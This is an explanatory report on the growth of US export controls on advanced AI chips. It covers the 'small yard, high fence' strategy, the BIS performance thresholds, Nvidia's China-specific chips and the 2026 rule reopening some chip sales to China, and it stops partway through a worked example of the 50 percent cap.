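# The expansion of US export controls on AI, and whether they are still narrowly targeted

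## How US export controls work and what "small yard, high fence" meant

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence, the machines that make those chips and, at times, the trained models. China is the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these restrictions. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of civilian goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items with both civilian and military applications.

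The United States used similar controls during the Cold War, when it worked with its partners through a committee, CoCom, to keep cutting-edge military technology from the Warsaw Pact countries. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a scholarly comparison of the two efforts, traces the current controls to the first Trump administration, which restricted exports to particular firms, notably the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. The Biden administration went much further. Its officials promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning that the government would control few technologies but control them strictly.

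BIS has revised the rules many times since then, under two presidents, both tightening and loosening them. Whether the yard is still small depends partly on which parts of a control one counts, since any part can grow while the others stay the same.

### What triggers a license requirement

An exporter checks the item, its destination, its recipient and its use to learn whether a shipment needs a license, which is BIS's advance permission to export. Any one of the four can trigger a license requirement.

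BIS gives each entry on its list of controlled items an export control classification number (ECCN). The first digit shows the category, and the letter after it shows the type of item: A for equipment and components, B for production and test equipment, D for software, and E for technology, meaning know-how. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 because category 3 is electronics, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090 because category 4 is computers. The rules group these chips and computers, with related items, as "advanced computing items". BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, added a control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, under 4E091, which classifies them as computer know-how.

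The code alone rarely determines whether an export needs a license. Each entry lists reasons for control, such as national security, and exporters check those reasons against the destination. The same AI chip can need a license for China but not for Japan. BIS also sorts countries into lettered groups. Country Group D:5, which recurs throughout the AI rules, covers the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For export control purposes, China includes Hong Kong, and the chip rules name Macau alongside the D:5 countries, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

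The best-known restriction on recipients is the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license. For many listed firms, the requirement applies to everything the EAR cover, including items that a neighboring company could buy without a license. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes BIS to list foreign persons and end uses that the government judges a threat to national security and foreign policy. In September 2025, BIS's Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to companies owned 50 percent or more by listed firms, but BIS soon suspended the rule through *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025).

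Exporters may also need a license when the recipient isn't on any list. For advanced computing items, the requirement depends on where the buyer's parent company is headquartered. BIS guidance from May 2026 confirmed that exporters need licenses for companies headquartered in D:5 countries, even when a subsidiary elsewhere takes delivery. This requirement dates to November 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

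The remaining trigger is use. If a rack of AI chips is bound for a data center in Japan, the chips have a controlled ECCN, but the destination doesn't trigger a license requirement. If the buyer is the Japanese subsidiary of a Beijing company, the exporter needs a license because of the recipient. Since November 2026, the exporter has also needed a license if it knows that a wholly Japanese buyer will rent a large amount of computing to that Beijing company. That requirement comes from the use, since neither the destination nor the buyer would trigger it.

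### Goods made outside the United States

The 2018 act lets BIS regulate exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a single foreign country, such as when a data center sells its servers to another company there. These powers alone would leave a large gap for AI chips, because American companies such as Nvidia design the chips but have them made in Taiwan.

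The foreign direct product rule applies US controls to goods made abroad with certain US technology or tools, even if the goods contain no American parts and never pass through the United States. The rule has several versions, each with conditions on the product and on its destination or recipient. An exporter in a third country has to meet the US license requirement only when both sets of conditions hold. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created further versions. The November 2026 rule kept the version for advanced computing items applicable to destinations worldwide, which Morrison Foerster considers a major development in itself.

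A foreign product can also fall under the EAR because it contains American parts. The *de minimis* provisions ordinarily exempt a product if its share of controlled US content is small enough. The same November rule withdraws that exemption when someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited data center use.

### From requirement to decision

A license requirement is a ban only if BIS refuses the licenses, so the review policy matters as much as the list. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses a license unless the applicant gives it a reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application against stated conditions without presuming refusal. BIS can move an item from one policy to the other without changing its ECCN. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to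 case-by-case review, so they stayed in the "yard" of controlled items but behind a somewhat lower fence. License exceptions also let an exporter ship a controlled item without applying for a license if the transaction meets set conditions.

BIS can impose a license requirement without a public rule by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that specified exports require a license. The letter binds only the company that receives it, so competitors are unaffected until they get their own. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant and a critic of the controls' growth, describes a prominent case from April 2025, when BIS wrote to Nvidia, AMD and Intel to require licenses, with a presumption of denial, for chips it had previously allowed them to sell. The published regulations therefore don't show the full extent of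 the controls.

BIS can change the published rules quickly too. It noted in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) that the 2018 act allows it to make such changes without first seeking public comment. BIS has issued many of the AI measures as "interim final rules", which take effect immediately and are open to comment afterward. The November 2026 rule took effect the day it was published, and comments were open for the next 60 days.

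### Where the phrase came from

Writers usually credit "small yard, high fence" to Robert Gates, defense secretary under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. The usual source appears to be his 2010 speech on reforming the export control system, but the prepared text does not contain the phrase. In *Export-Control Reform*, Gates (2010) called for "a system where higher walls are placed around fewer, more critical items". He may have used the more famous wording on another occasion. The Arms Control Association's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul* says the reform was commonly described at the time as "higher fences around fewer items", so at least the fence metaphor was already in use.

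Gates complained that the government controlled too many items to control any of them well. As a CIA official in 1982, he had tracked prohibited transfers of US technology, and he recalled a list so long that his staff spent their time on things "you could buy at RadioShack". By 2010 the government was reviewing tens of thousands of applications for exports to EU and NATO countries and approving well over 95 percent of them. He wanted to clear away the easy cases so that officials could concentrate on the rest and control them strictly. He also wanted items to "cascade" to a lower level of control as they became less sensitive. Later that year a BIS official, Hill (2010), described the planned tiers as a way to set stricter or looser controls for different users, destinations and uses.

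The exact phrase "small yard, high fence" appears in *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*, an essay by Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2018. They attributed it to Gates and explained that it meant choosing selectively which technologies to protect and protecting those aggressively. They were arguing against the first Trump administration, which they believed was heading toward a general separation of the American and Chinese technology sectors.

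Seven months later, Sacks recommended the same approach to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and proposed tests for what belongs in the yard. A technology deserves stricter control if it meets three conditions: it is essential to military technology, not merely usable by armed forces; few experts outside the United States and like-minded countries understand it; and the United States is truly ahead, with no country that lacks similar controls developing it. She wanted officials and outside experts to keep repeating this review. Few later statements of the strategy are this exact, and advanced AI chips would not easily pass all her tests. They are commercial products that armies may also use, and much of the current debate is about whether they are "essential" to military power.

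Gates used the idea to argue for taking items off a list, and Laskai and Sacks used it in their 2018 essay to argue against a wave of new restrictions. The Biden administration used it to introduce restrictions.

### Sullivan's two aims

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, adopted the phrase "small yard, high fence" on 12 October 2022, five days after BIS issued the first broad AI chip controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the Biden-Harris Administration's National Security Strategy* (2022), he said the concept had been around think tanks and universities for years, and added, "We are now implementing it." He put "chokepoints for foundational technologies" inside the yard. He said the new restrictions covered advanced chips, supercomputing and chipmaking tools, which help to build weapons of mass destruction, hypersonic missiles and autonomous systems,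 and to carry out mass surveillance.

Less than a month earlier, Sullivan had announced a different aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project Global Emerging Technologies Summit* (2022). He said the United States had followed a "sliding scale" in certain key technologies, trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors, and argued that this no longer suited the times. Some technologies, including advanced logic and memory chips, were so foundational that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in them, he said. He also argued that the controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine showed that export controls could impose costs on an adversary and over time degrade its forces, as well as prevent transfers.

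"Small yard" is about which technologies to control, and "as large of a lead as possible" is about how far to hold a rival back in them. A government can pursue both, and nothing in Sullivan's speeches suggests that he saw a conflict. But the two aims lead to different policies as technology improves. On a sliding scale, the government releases older chips whenever the frontier moves on, much as Gates wanted items to cascade downward. If the aim is the largest possible lead, it has little reason to release anything. A speed limit that caught only the best chips in the world in one year will catch middling ones a few years later, so the controls will cover more of the market even if the rules don't change.

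Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a sharper break. In *Emily Kilcrease, Senior Fellow at CNAS, speaks to USSC's Economic Security in a Turbulent World conference*, she says the original conception of "small yard, high fence" was to stay one to two generations ahead. On her account, Sullivan kept the slogan but dropped that standard. This is one reading of the history, since Gates did not specify a number of generations in his speech, but it fits his plan to relax controls as items aged. A commentary that CNAS (2024) published at the end of Biden's term identified another tension, between transforming the geopolitics of technology and leaving the global economic order undisturbed.

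Sullivan made his fullest promise of restraint at the Brookings Institution on 27 April 2023, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*. He denied Beijing's charge that the measures were a "technology blockade". He said they concerned "a narrow slice of technology" and a few countries that were "intent on challenging us militarily." Export controls would stay "narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance", and ordinary trade would continue. Later controls can be judged against this promise, at least under the Biden administration, since the second Trump administration inherited the controls without having made the promise.

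### The main measures

BIS made its first major overhaul of the October 2022 controls a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* that BIS presented the revision as a way to close loopholes. The firm also reported that the press expected further updates at least once a year; the updates came more often than that.

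| Date | Measure | Part of the controls affected |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS issues controls on advanced AI chips, supercomputing and chipmaking tools for China | Items, uses |
| 17 November 2023 | Revised chip controls take effect, with more products, more countries and a headquarters test | Items, destinations, recipients |
| 5 December 2024 | BIS publishes new foreign direct product rules and revises the chip and chipmaking controls | Items, foreign-made goods |
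| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide chip licensing and a control on some model weights | Items, destinations |
| January 2025 | The Foundry Due Diligence Rule presumes that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips | Items |
| April 2025 | BIS sends is-informed letters to Nvidia, AMD and Intel | Items, review policy |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Items, destinations (loosened) |
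| 30 September 2025 | BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule | Recipients |
| 10 November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Recipients (loosened) |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS publishes a policy of case-by-case review for certain chips for China | Review policy (loosened) |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms that the headquarters test still applies worldwide | Recipients |
| 9 November 2026 | BIS extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027 | Recipients (still loosened) |
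| 19 November 2026 | The Remote Access Rule restricts chips for data centers that serve D:5 companies, adds five countries to the chip controls and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Uses, destinations; model weights (loosened) |

Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend of expansion, "albeit in fits and starts". The most sweeping measure in the table, the AI Diffusion Rule, never took effect. Its main requirements were to apply from 15 May 2025, but BIS gave up on enforcing them two days before, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Counting the rules issued would therefore overstate the growth, while reading the rulebook without the letters would understate it. The May 2026 guidance is hard to count either way. By Crowell & Moring's account, it cleared up an ambiguity about a requirement already in force, but an exporter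 who thought the requirement no longer applied would have seen it as new.

### Three senses of "outgrown"

Sullivan's promise at Brookings had separate parts, and the controls could break one while keeping the others.

The controls could come to cover more technology than the strategy intended. BIS might add new kinds of items, such as memory chips or model weights, or lower a threshold to cover weaker chips. It might also leave a threshold unchanged while the industry advances, so that more chips exceed it. The standard here is Sullivan's "narrow slice", but he never said how narrow.

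The controls could outgrow the "small yard" in reach, by covering more companies, countries and uses for the same items. This is the hardest kind of growth to judge. The November 2026 rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for certain US-owned buyers, and none of those countries is "intent on challenging us militarily". But BIS gave the risk of diversion as its reason, meaning that chips might pass through these countries to China. Similarly, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presented the data center control as a way to stop companies getting around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the term US agencies have used for AI since an executive order of 2026.) A defender can fairly call these rules a higher fence around the same yard, while a chip buyer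 in São Paulo who now needs US permission can fairly reply that the yard has expanded to include him. The metaphor does not settle which of them is right, so it helps to record growth in reach separately from growth in the technology covered.

The controls could also outgrow the strategy by serving a wider purpose. Their stated purpose was to keep China from tilting the military balance. A wider one might be to slow China's civilian economy, protect American companies' commercial lead or gain leverage in trade talks. It is difficult to infer a regulation's purpose from its text. Controls that cover every company headquartered in China, whatever its business, look like an attempt to hold back the whole economy, and Kilcrease recalls that earlier policy tried to distinguish civilian buyers from military ones. But under China's official policy of "military-civil fusion", its armed forces are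 meant to draw on civilian technology. If they can, a control on military buyers alone may be easy to evade, and a broad rule could still have a narrow aim. The aim was also never purely about the military balance, since Sullivan had included mass surveillance on his list in October 2022. The purpose could even change while the rules stayed the same. A government could keep the same license requirement for the same chips, countries and buyers, but begin to grant or refuse licenses according to how trade negotiations were going.

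## Which AI chips are controlled: the performance thresholds

It is easier to measure how much more technology the controls cover than how far their reach or purpose has grown, because BIS uses numerical limits to decide which AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090. It set the main limits in October 2022 and replaced them a year later. After each rule, Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, made new versions for China that stayed just within the limits, and the US government then moved to restrict those too.

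### The 2022 test: arithmetic and connections

In October 2022, BIS controlled a chip under 3A090 if it met both of two conditions. The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting traffic in both directions but not traffic to working memory. It also had to have an arithmetic score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation.

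Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent a number. Many AI chips run faster at lower precision, doing twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Multiplying speed by bit length gives such a chip the same score either way. In BIS's example, a chip would reach 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

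Nvidia's A100, its leading data-center chip from 2020, performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4 percent over the limit. Its connections to other chips carry 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit. Whatever BIS's reasoning, both limits closely matched a chip that was then two years old. The H100, which Nvidia was just bringing to market, scores about 15,800.

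These scores come from specifications, not tests of real work. BIS uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, assuming that every part of the chip is working at once. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and their makers often advertise the doubled speed that results, but BIS counts only the speed without this shortcut. The A100's score is therefore based on 312 trillion operations per second, not the 624 trillion that Nvidia also advertises.

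### Slower connections: the A800 and H800

A company could keep a chip out of 3A090 by designing it to miss either condition. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers. It matched the A100's arithmetic speed, but its connections carried 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's connection speed cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. Limiting connection speed only in software might not have been enough, because BIS had included chips that were "programmable" to reach 600.

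Connection speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging intermediate results, and slow connections leave the chips waiting for data. Engineers can reduce the waiting by sending less data between chips or by sending it while the chips are calculating. The Chinese company DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

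By October 2023, BIS had concluded that some chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". That description fits the A800 and H800. BIS dropped the connection test, so a chip with enough arithmetic speed fell under 3A090 however slow its connection to other chips was.

BIS also wanted a simpler rule. Companies had pointed out that there were several ways to count a chip's operations and that the 2022 notes didn't specify which to use. The earlier text also had separate calculations for digital, analog and mixed designs. BIS replaced these methods with a single measure, total processing performance (TPP).

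### The 2023 test: TPP and performance density

The October 2023 rule uses two formulas:

- TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length
- Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. The A100 can perform 156 trillion steps per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as its 2022 score. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs. The exporter uses the highest TPP if it differs by bit length.

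The applicable die area is the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic silicon made with "non-planar" transistors, the three-dimensional kind that manufacturers use in their more advanced processes. Performance density therefore roughly measures how much computing power the chip has per square millimeter.

BIS combined the two measures to create two tiers. A chip belongs to a tier if it satisfies either of that tier's rows.

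| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

BIS added density to stop buyers from getting around a per-chip limit by buying more, smaller chips. If a designer split a chip with a TPP of 4,800 into three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each, all three would fall below a limit of 4,800, though together they would offer the same arithmetic speed. Their density would be the same as the original's, so a density test could still identify them.

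The thresholds fit this purpose. At a density of 5.92, a chip needs about 811 square millimeters of silicon to reach a TPP of 4,800. That is close to the size of the A100 (826) and the H100 (814), which are near the largest single piece of silicon that standard equipment can print. For a chip that big, the two rows of 3A090.a set almost the same limit. The density threshold matters for smaller chips. A chip with 300 square millimeters of silicon and a TPP of 1,800 has a density of 6, so it falls in the top tier with little more than a third of the A100's speed.

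The lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips that BIS considered less powerful but still useful for training large AI systems if the buyer had enough money. Three kinds of data-center chip remained outside both tiers: those with a TPP below 1,600, those between 1,600 and 2,400 with a density under 3.2, and those between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density under 1.6. The last gap has little practical use because a chip would need more than 1,500 square millimeters of advanced silicon to fit into it.

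BIS wrote that the new paragraphs "expand the scope of control" compared with 2022. The lowest score that could put a chip under 3A090 fell from 4,800 to 1,600. BIS meant to keep buyers from assembling the same computing power out of smaller chips, which is a reason to see the change as closing a loophole in the 2022 rule. But customers with no interest in training large models also bought some of the smaller chips, and exporters now had to check those sales too.

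The performance limits also apply to products with other codes. A server with encryption hardware, for example, may have a code for encryption products. In 2022 BIS covered such cases with a general phrase about any listed item that met the limits, and companies objected that this was nearly unworkable. In 2023 it made this part of the rule narrower and clearer by naming nine other codes and giving each a ".z" paragraph for products that meet the limits of 3A090 or 4A090.

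The line between the two tiers became more important in January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule applied its worldwide license requirement to the top tier (3A090.a) but not the lower tier (3A090.b), according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. When BIS decided not to enforce that rule, the top tier went back to the requirement based on the buyer's headquarters. The lower tier had been under that requirement all along, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

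### Slower arithmetic: the H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368, just over 1 percent below the 2,400 limit. Nvidia built it on the same large piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 2.9. Both figures kept the chip outside 3A090.b.

The H20's large area of silicon helped keep it out of the lower tier of controls. The chip has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, which means much of the silicon's capacity goes unused, but the performance density formula divides TPP by the whole area. If Nvidia had reached the same TPP with 700 square millimeters, the density would have been about 3.4 and the chip would have fallen into the lower tier.

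Because BIS had dropped the connection test, Nvidia could give the H20 the full connection speed of 900 gigabytes per second, which it had reduced for the H800. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the original H100, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350. TPP doesn't measure connection speed or memory speed.

The H20 was much worse than the H100 for training models, but its fast memory made it good at running them. A language model produces text piece by piece, and for each piece the chip must read a large part of the model's weights from memory. The chip often spends more time waiting for the weights than calculating with them. Reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, made text generation a larger part of AI computing after 2023.

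BIS restricted the H20 through the is-informed letter it sent to Nvidia in April 2025, rather than by setting a new public threshold. Nvidia told investors that the letter covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its connection bandwidth or a combination of the two. The letter brought back bandwidth as a test, but it applied only to Nvidia. That summer, the H20 was still outside the public limits in 3A090.

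Restricting the A800 can more plausibly be called a mere repair than restricting the H20. The A800 was nearly a substitute for a chip that BIS had already decided to control, so covering it kept the policy where it was. But BIS justified its 2023 limits mainly by the need to control chips for *training* AI, and the H20 was poor at that. Restricting it was a decision to expand the controls to chips for *running* AI. There may have been good security reasons to do so, since an army that uses AI has to run it.

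### Gaming chips and the notification tier

Graphics chips for gaming computers do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips and often have high performance density, so the 2023 limits would have covered many of them without an exclusion. BIS therefore exempted chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are neither designed nor marketed for data centers.

BIS said the exclusion was meant to keep the new limits from covering more and more of these chips over time. It evidently foresaw that a fixed limit would become stricter as products improved. But the exclusion itself has a fixed TPP limit. Nvidia's top gaming card of 2020, the RTX 3090, has a TPP of about 2,300, less than half the limit. Its 2022 successor, the RTX 4090, has a TPP of about 5,300, and the 2025 RTX 5090 about 6,700. Nvidia again made versions for China, including the RTX 5090 D, which has a TPP of about 4,750.

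So far this affects only the most expensive cards. The next model down in 2025, the RTX 5080, scores about 3,600. But if gaming chips keep improving, ordinary models will pass 4,800 too, and BIS will have to raise the threshold or control them. In 2023, BIS asked the public how to better separate out chips that raise no concern about large-scale training.

BIS created License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) for chips that exceed the limits but worried it less. It covers data-center chips in 3A090.b, and chips in 3A090.a that have a TPP of 4,800 or more but are not for data centers. Under the 2023 terms, a company must notify BIS before its first shipment of such chips to China and must have a written purchase order, unless the chips are commercial samples. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the notice. If they don't object, the company gets a confirmation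 number and can ship without a license; otherwise, it can't use the exception.

A notification is faster than a license application, but the government can still stop the sale. NAC is unavailable for military uses and military buyers, which makes it one of the few parts of the chip controls that still distinguish between civilian and military customers in China. It does not cover data-center chips in 3A090.a, even for civilian buyers.

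### What a fixed limit does as chips improve

The 2023 performance thresholds were still in place in late 2026. BIS has added a third paragraph, 3A090.c, for high-bandwidth memory, and it has told foundries to presume that certain advanced chips belong in 3A090.a. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November 2026 rule does not include a change to the thresholds. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS described the rule's requirements for five more countries as additions to the existing requirements for advanced chips.

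The chips have not stood still. The scores below follow from the manufacturers' published speeds, without the doubling for skipped zeros.

| Chip | Introduced | Approximate TPP | Multiple of 4,800 | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 2,000 | 0.4 | Outside | Outside |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 1.0 | 3A090 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 3.3 | 3A090 | 3A090.a |
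| Nvidia A800 (for China) | 2022 | 4,992 | 1.0 | Outside | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H800 (for China) | 2023 | 15,800 | 3.3 | Outside | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H20 (for China) | 2024 | 2,368 | 0.5 | Outside | Outside |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,800 | 3.3 | 3A090 | 3A090.a |
| AMD MI325X | 2024 | 20,900 | 4.4 | 3A090 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 7.5 | 3A090 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 60,000 | 12.5 | 3A090 | 3A090.a |

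When BIS wrote the first rule, Nvidia's newest flagship chip outside the limits was the V100, two generations behind the H100. That is close to the "couple of generations" lead that Sullivan had said was no longer enough. The V100 is still the newest flagship outside the limits, but it is now three generations behind the B200, so the gap has grown even though BIS never decided to widen it.

Another way to see the change is to compare the best chips with the 2,400 limit that shaped the H20. A chip just under that limit has 48 percent of the A100's arithmetic speed, 15 percent of the H100's, 7 percent of the B200's and 4 percent of the B300's. (The B300 owes some of its score to 4-bit operations, which developers use mostly to run models. At 8 bits it is about as fast as the B200.)

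Rising performance density has extended the limits' reach even more for small chips. At the A100's density, a data-center chip needs about 265 square millimeters of silicon to reach a TPP of 1,600 and enter the top tier. At the H100's density, it needs only a little over 80, about a tenth of the H100's size. The limits used to cover only the top of the range but now cover most of it, because a new data-center AI chip made with current technology will almost always exceed them unless it is very small or its designer has deliberately limited its performance.

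BIS's lowest limit is low enough to cover some laptop processors. In 2022, BIS created a category, 3A991.p, for chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second at any bit length. Microsoft now expects 40 trillion from the AI processor in a laptop with its "Copilot+" label. The category's license requirement applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea, not to China in general. A year after creating the category, BIS made these chips eligible for an exception meant for consumer devices because it considered them "low-level items".

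Whether this drift makes the AI chip controls too broad depends on what the limits are for. The limits would have risen as the best chips improved under the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected. But if the aim is to deny China the computing it needs for particular military uses, faster chips elsewhere don't matter. An A100 is as fast in 2026 as it was in 2022, and better algorithms let its owner do more with it, so BIS would have no reason to release it and might even have a reason to lower the limits. BIS explained the limits in terms of military uses, which fits this aim better than a sliding scale. But Sullivan also promised a "narrow slice of technology", and a limit that covers nearly every new data-center AI chip is hard to describe that way, even if BIS hasn't changed it.

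In January 2026, BIS took some of this progress into account without changing 3A090. It set higher thresholds for license applications, at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, and moved chips below both to case-by-case review for China. These include the H200 and the MI325X. The MI325X is within half a percent of the TPP limit, while the B200 is far above it. This change resembles the "cascade" that Gates wanted, except that he also wanted to take items off the list.

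BIS also tried to prevent Nvidia from designing another chip for China that falls just under the threshold, like the H20. Only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out in January 2026 qualify, and a company's shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China would fail both conditions, even if its performance were under 21,000. The exporter must also have an independent American laboratory confirm each shipment's performance, so BIS no longer relies only on the manufacturer's published specifications. But the new threshold is fixed, like the old ones, and newer chips can't qualify, so the rule won't keep up with the most advanced chips either.

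## How licenses are decided, and the reopening of some chip sales to China

Between April 2025 and January 2026, the second Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China, allowed them again, and then opened a route for sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's arithmetic speed. It did this without changing the thresholds in 3A090.

| Chip | Period | License needed for China? | Treatment of applications |
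|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Before April 2025 | Not ordinarily | None needed |
| H20 | April to July 2025 | Yes, under the letter to Nvidia | Presumption of denial |
| H20 | From July 2025 | Yes, under the letter | Government promises approval |
| H200 | Before January 2026 | Yes, under 3A090 | Presumption of denial |
| H200 | From January 2026 | Yes, under 3A090 | Case by case, with conditions |
| B200 | Throughout | Yes, under 3A090 | Presumption of denial |

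An exporter applies online to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS sends the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which normally have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If the departments disagree, the case goes to a committee under a BIS chair, and a department that disagrees with the committee's decision can appeal, ultimately to the president. The review policy gives these officials their starting point. It also affects who applies, since few companies will spend time on an application that BIS is likely to refuse. In the January 2026 rule, BIS predicted about 100 more applications a year for that reason.

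### The H20: stopped, released and mostly unsold

The April 2025 letter left Nvidia with chips it had made for China and could no longer sell there, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge. In *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, Becher describes a quiet reversal three months later, when the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. The license requirement remained, but the government now intended to approve the applications.

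In August the administration planned to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15 percent of the proceeds, Fortune (2025) reported. The plan was legally awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control act forbids charging a fee to consider a license application. At the end of the month Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said the government still hadn't published a regulation requiring the payment.

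Nvidia sold no H20 chips to China that quarter. It estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the next quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. It sold about $50 million worth, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China. By late 2025, Beijing was doing more than Washington to keep the chip out of China. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July to answer questions about alleged security risks in the H20, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it.

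### Which exports qualify under the January 2026 rule

After a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. He wrote on social media that 25 percent would go to the United States, as ArcaMax reported. On 15 January 2026, BIS published the rule that put the decision into effect.

To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must fall below the rule's limits on both TPP (21,000) and "total DRAM bandwidth" (6,500 gigabytes per second). This bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between the chip and all of its working memory, whether in the same package or elsewhere on the board. The H200, at about 4,800, and the MI325X, at about 6,000, are under the bandwidth limit. The B200, at about 8,000, exceeds it, as well as the TPP limit. The H20 letter had applied a memory bandwidth test only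 to Nvidia, and the rule made such a test public.

The route also covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from third countries, for the other countries in Group D:5, and for Chinese companies' operations elsewhere. For example, a customer in Singapore with a Chinese parent would still face denial, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). A Chinese internet company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shenzhen than for one in Singapore.

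The exporter must certify that there is enough supply in the United States, so that sales to China won't delay any American customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips. It must also certify that making the chips for China won't take factory capacity away from chips of similar or better quality for American users. These conditions protect American buyers in a tight market and have little to do with how a Chinese buyer might use the chips.

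### The 50 percent cap, worked through

Suppose Nvidia has shipped 1.6 million H200s to customers for use in the United States since the chip went on sale in 2024. The cap applies to total TPP, which is 1.6 million × 15,800, or about 25.3 billion. Nvidia may export half of that, about 12.6 billion, to China and Macau. Dividing by 15,800 gives 800,000 chips. When only one model is counted, the TPP cancels out, so Nvidia may export one chip for every two it has shipped for US use.

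If Nvidia has already exported 500,000 H200s, it can apply to export 300,000 more. If American customers then buy another 300,000, the cap rises by 150,000.

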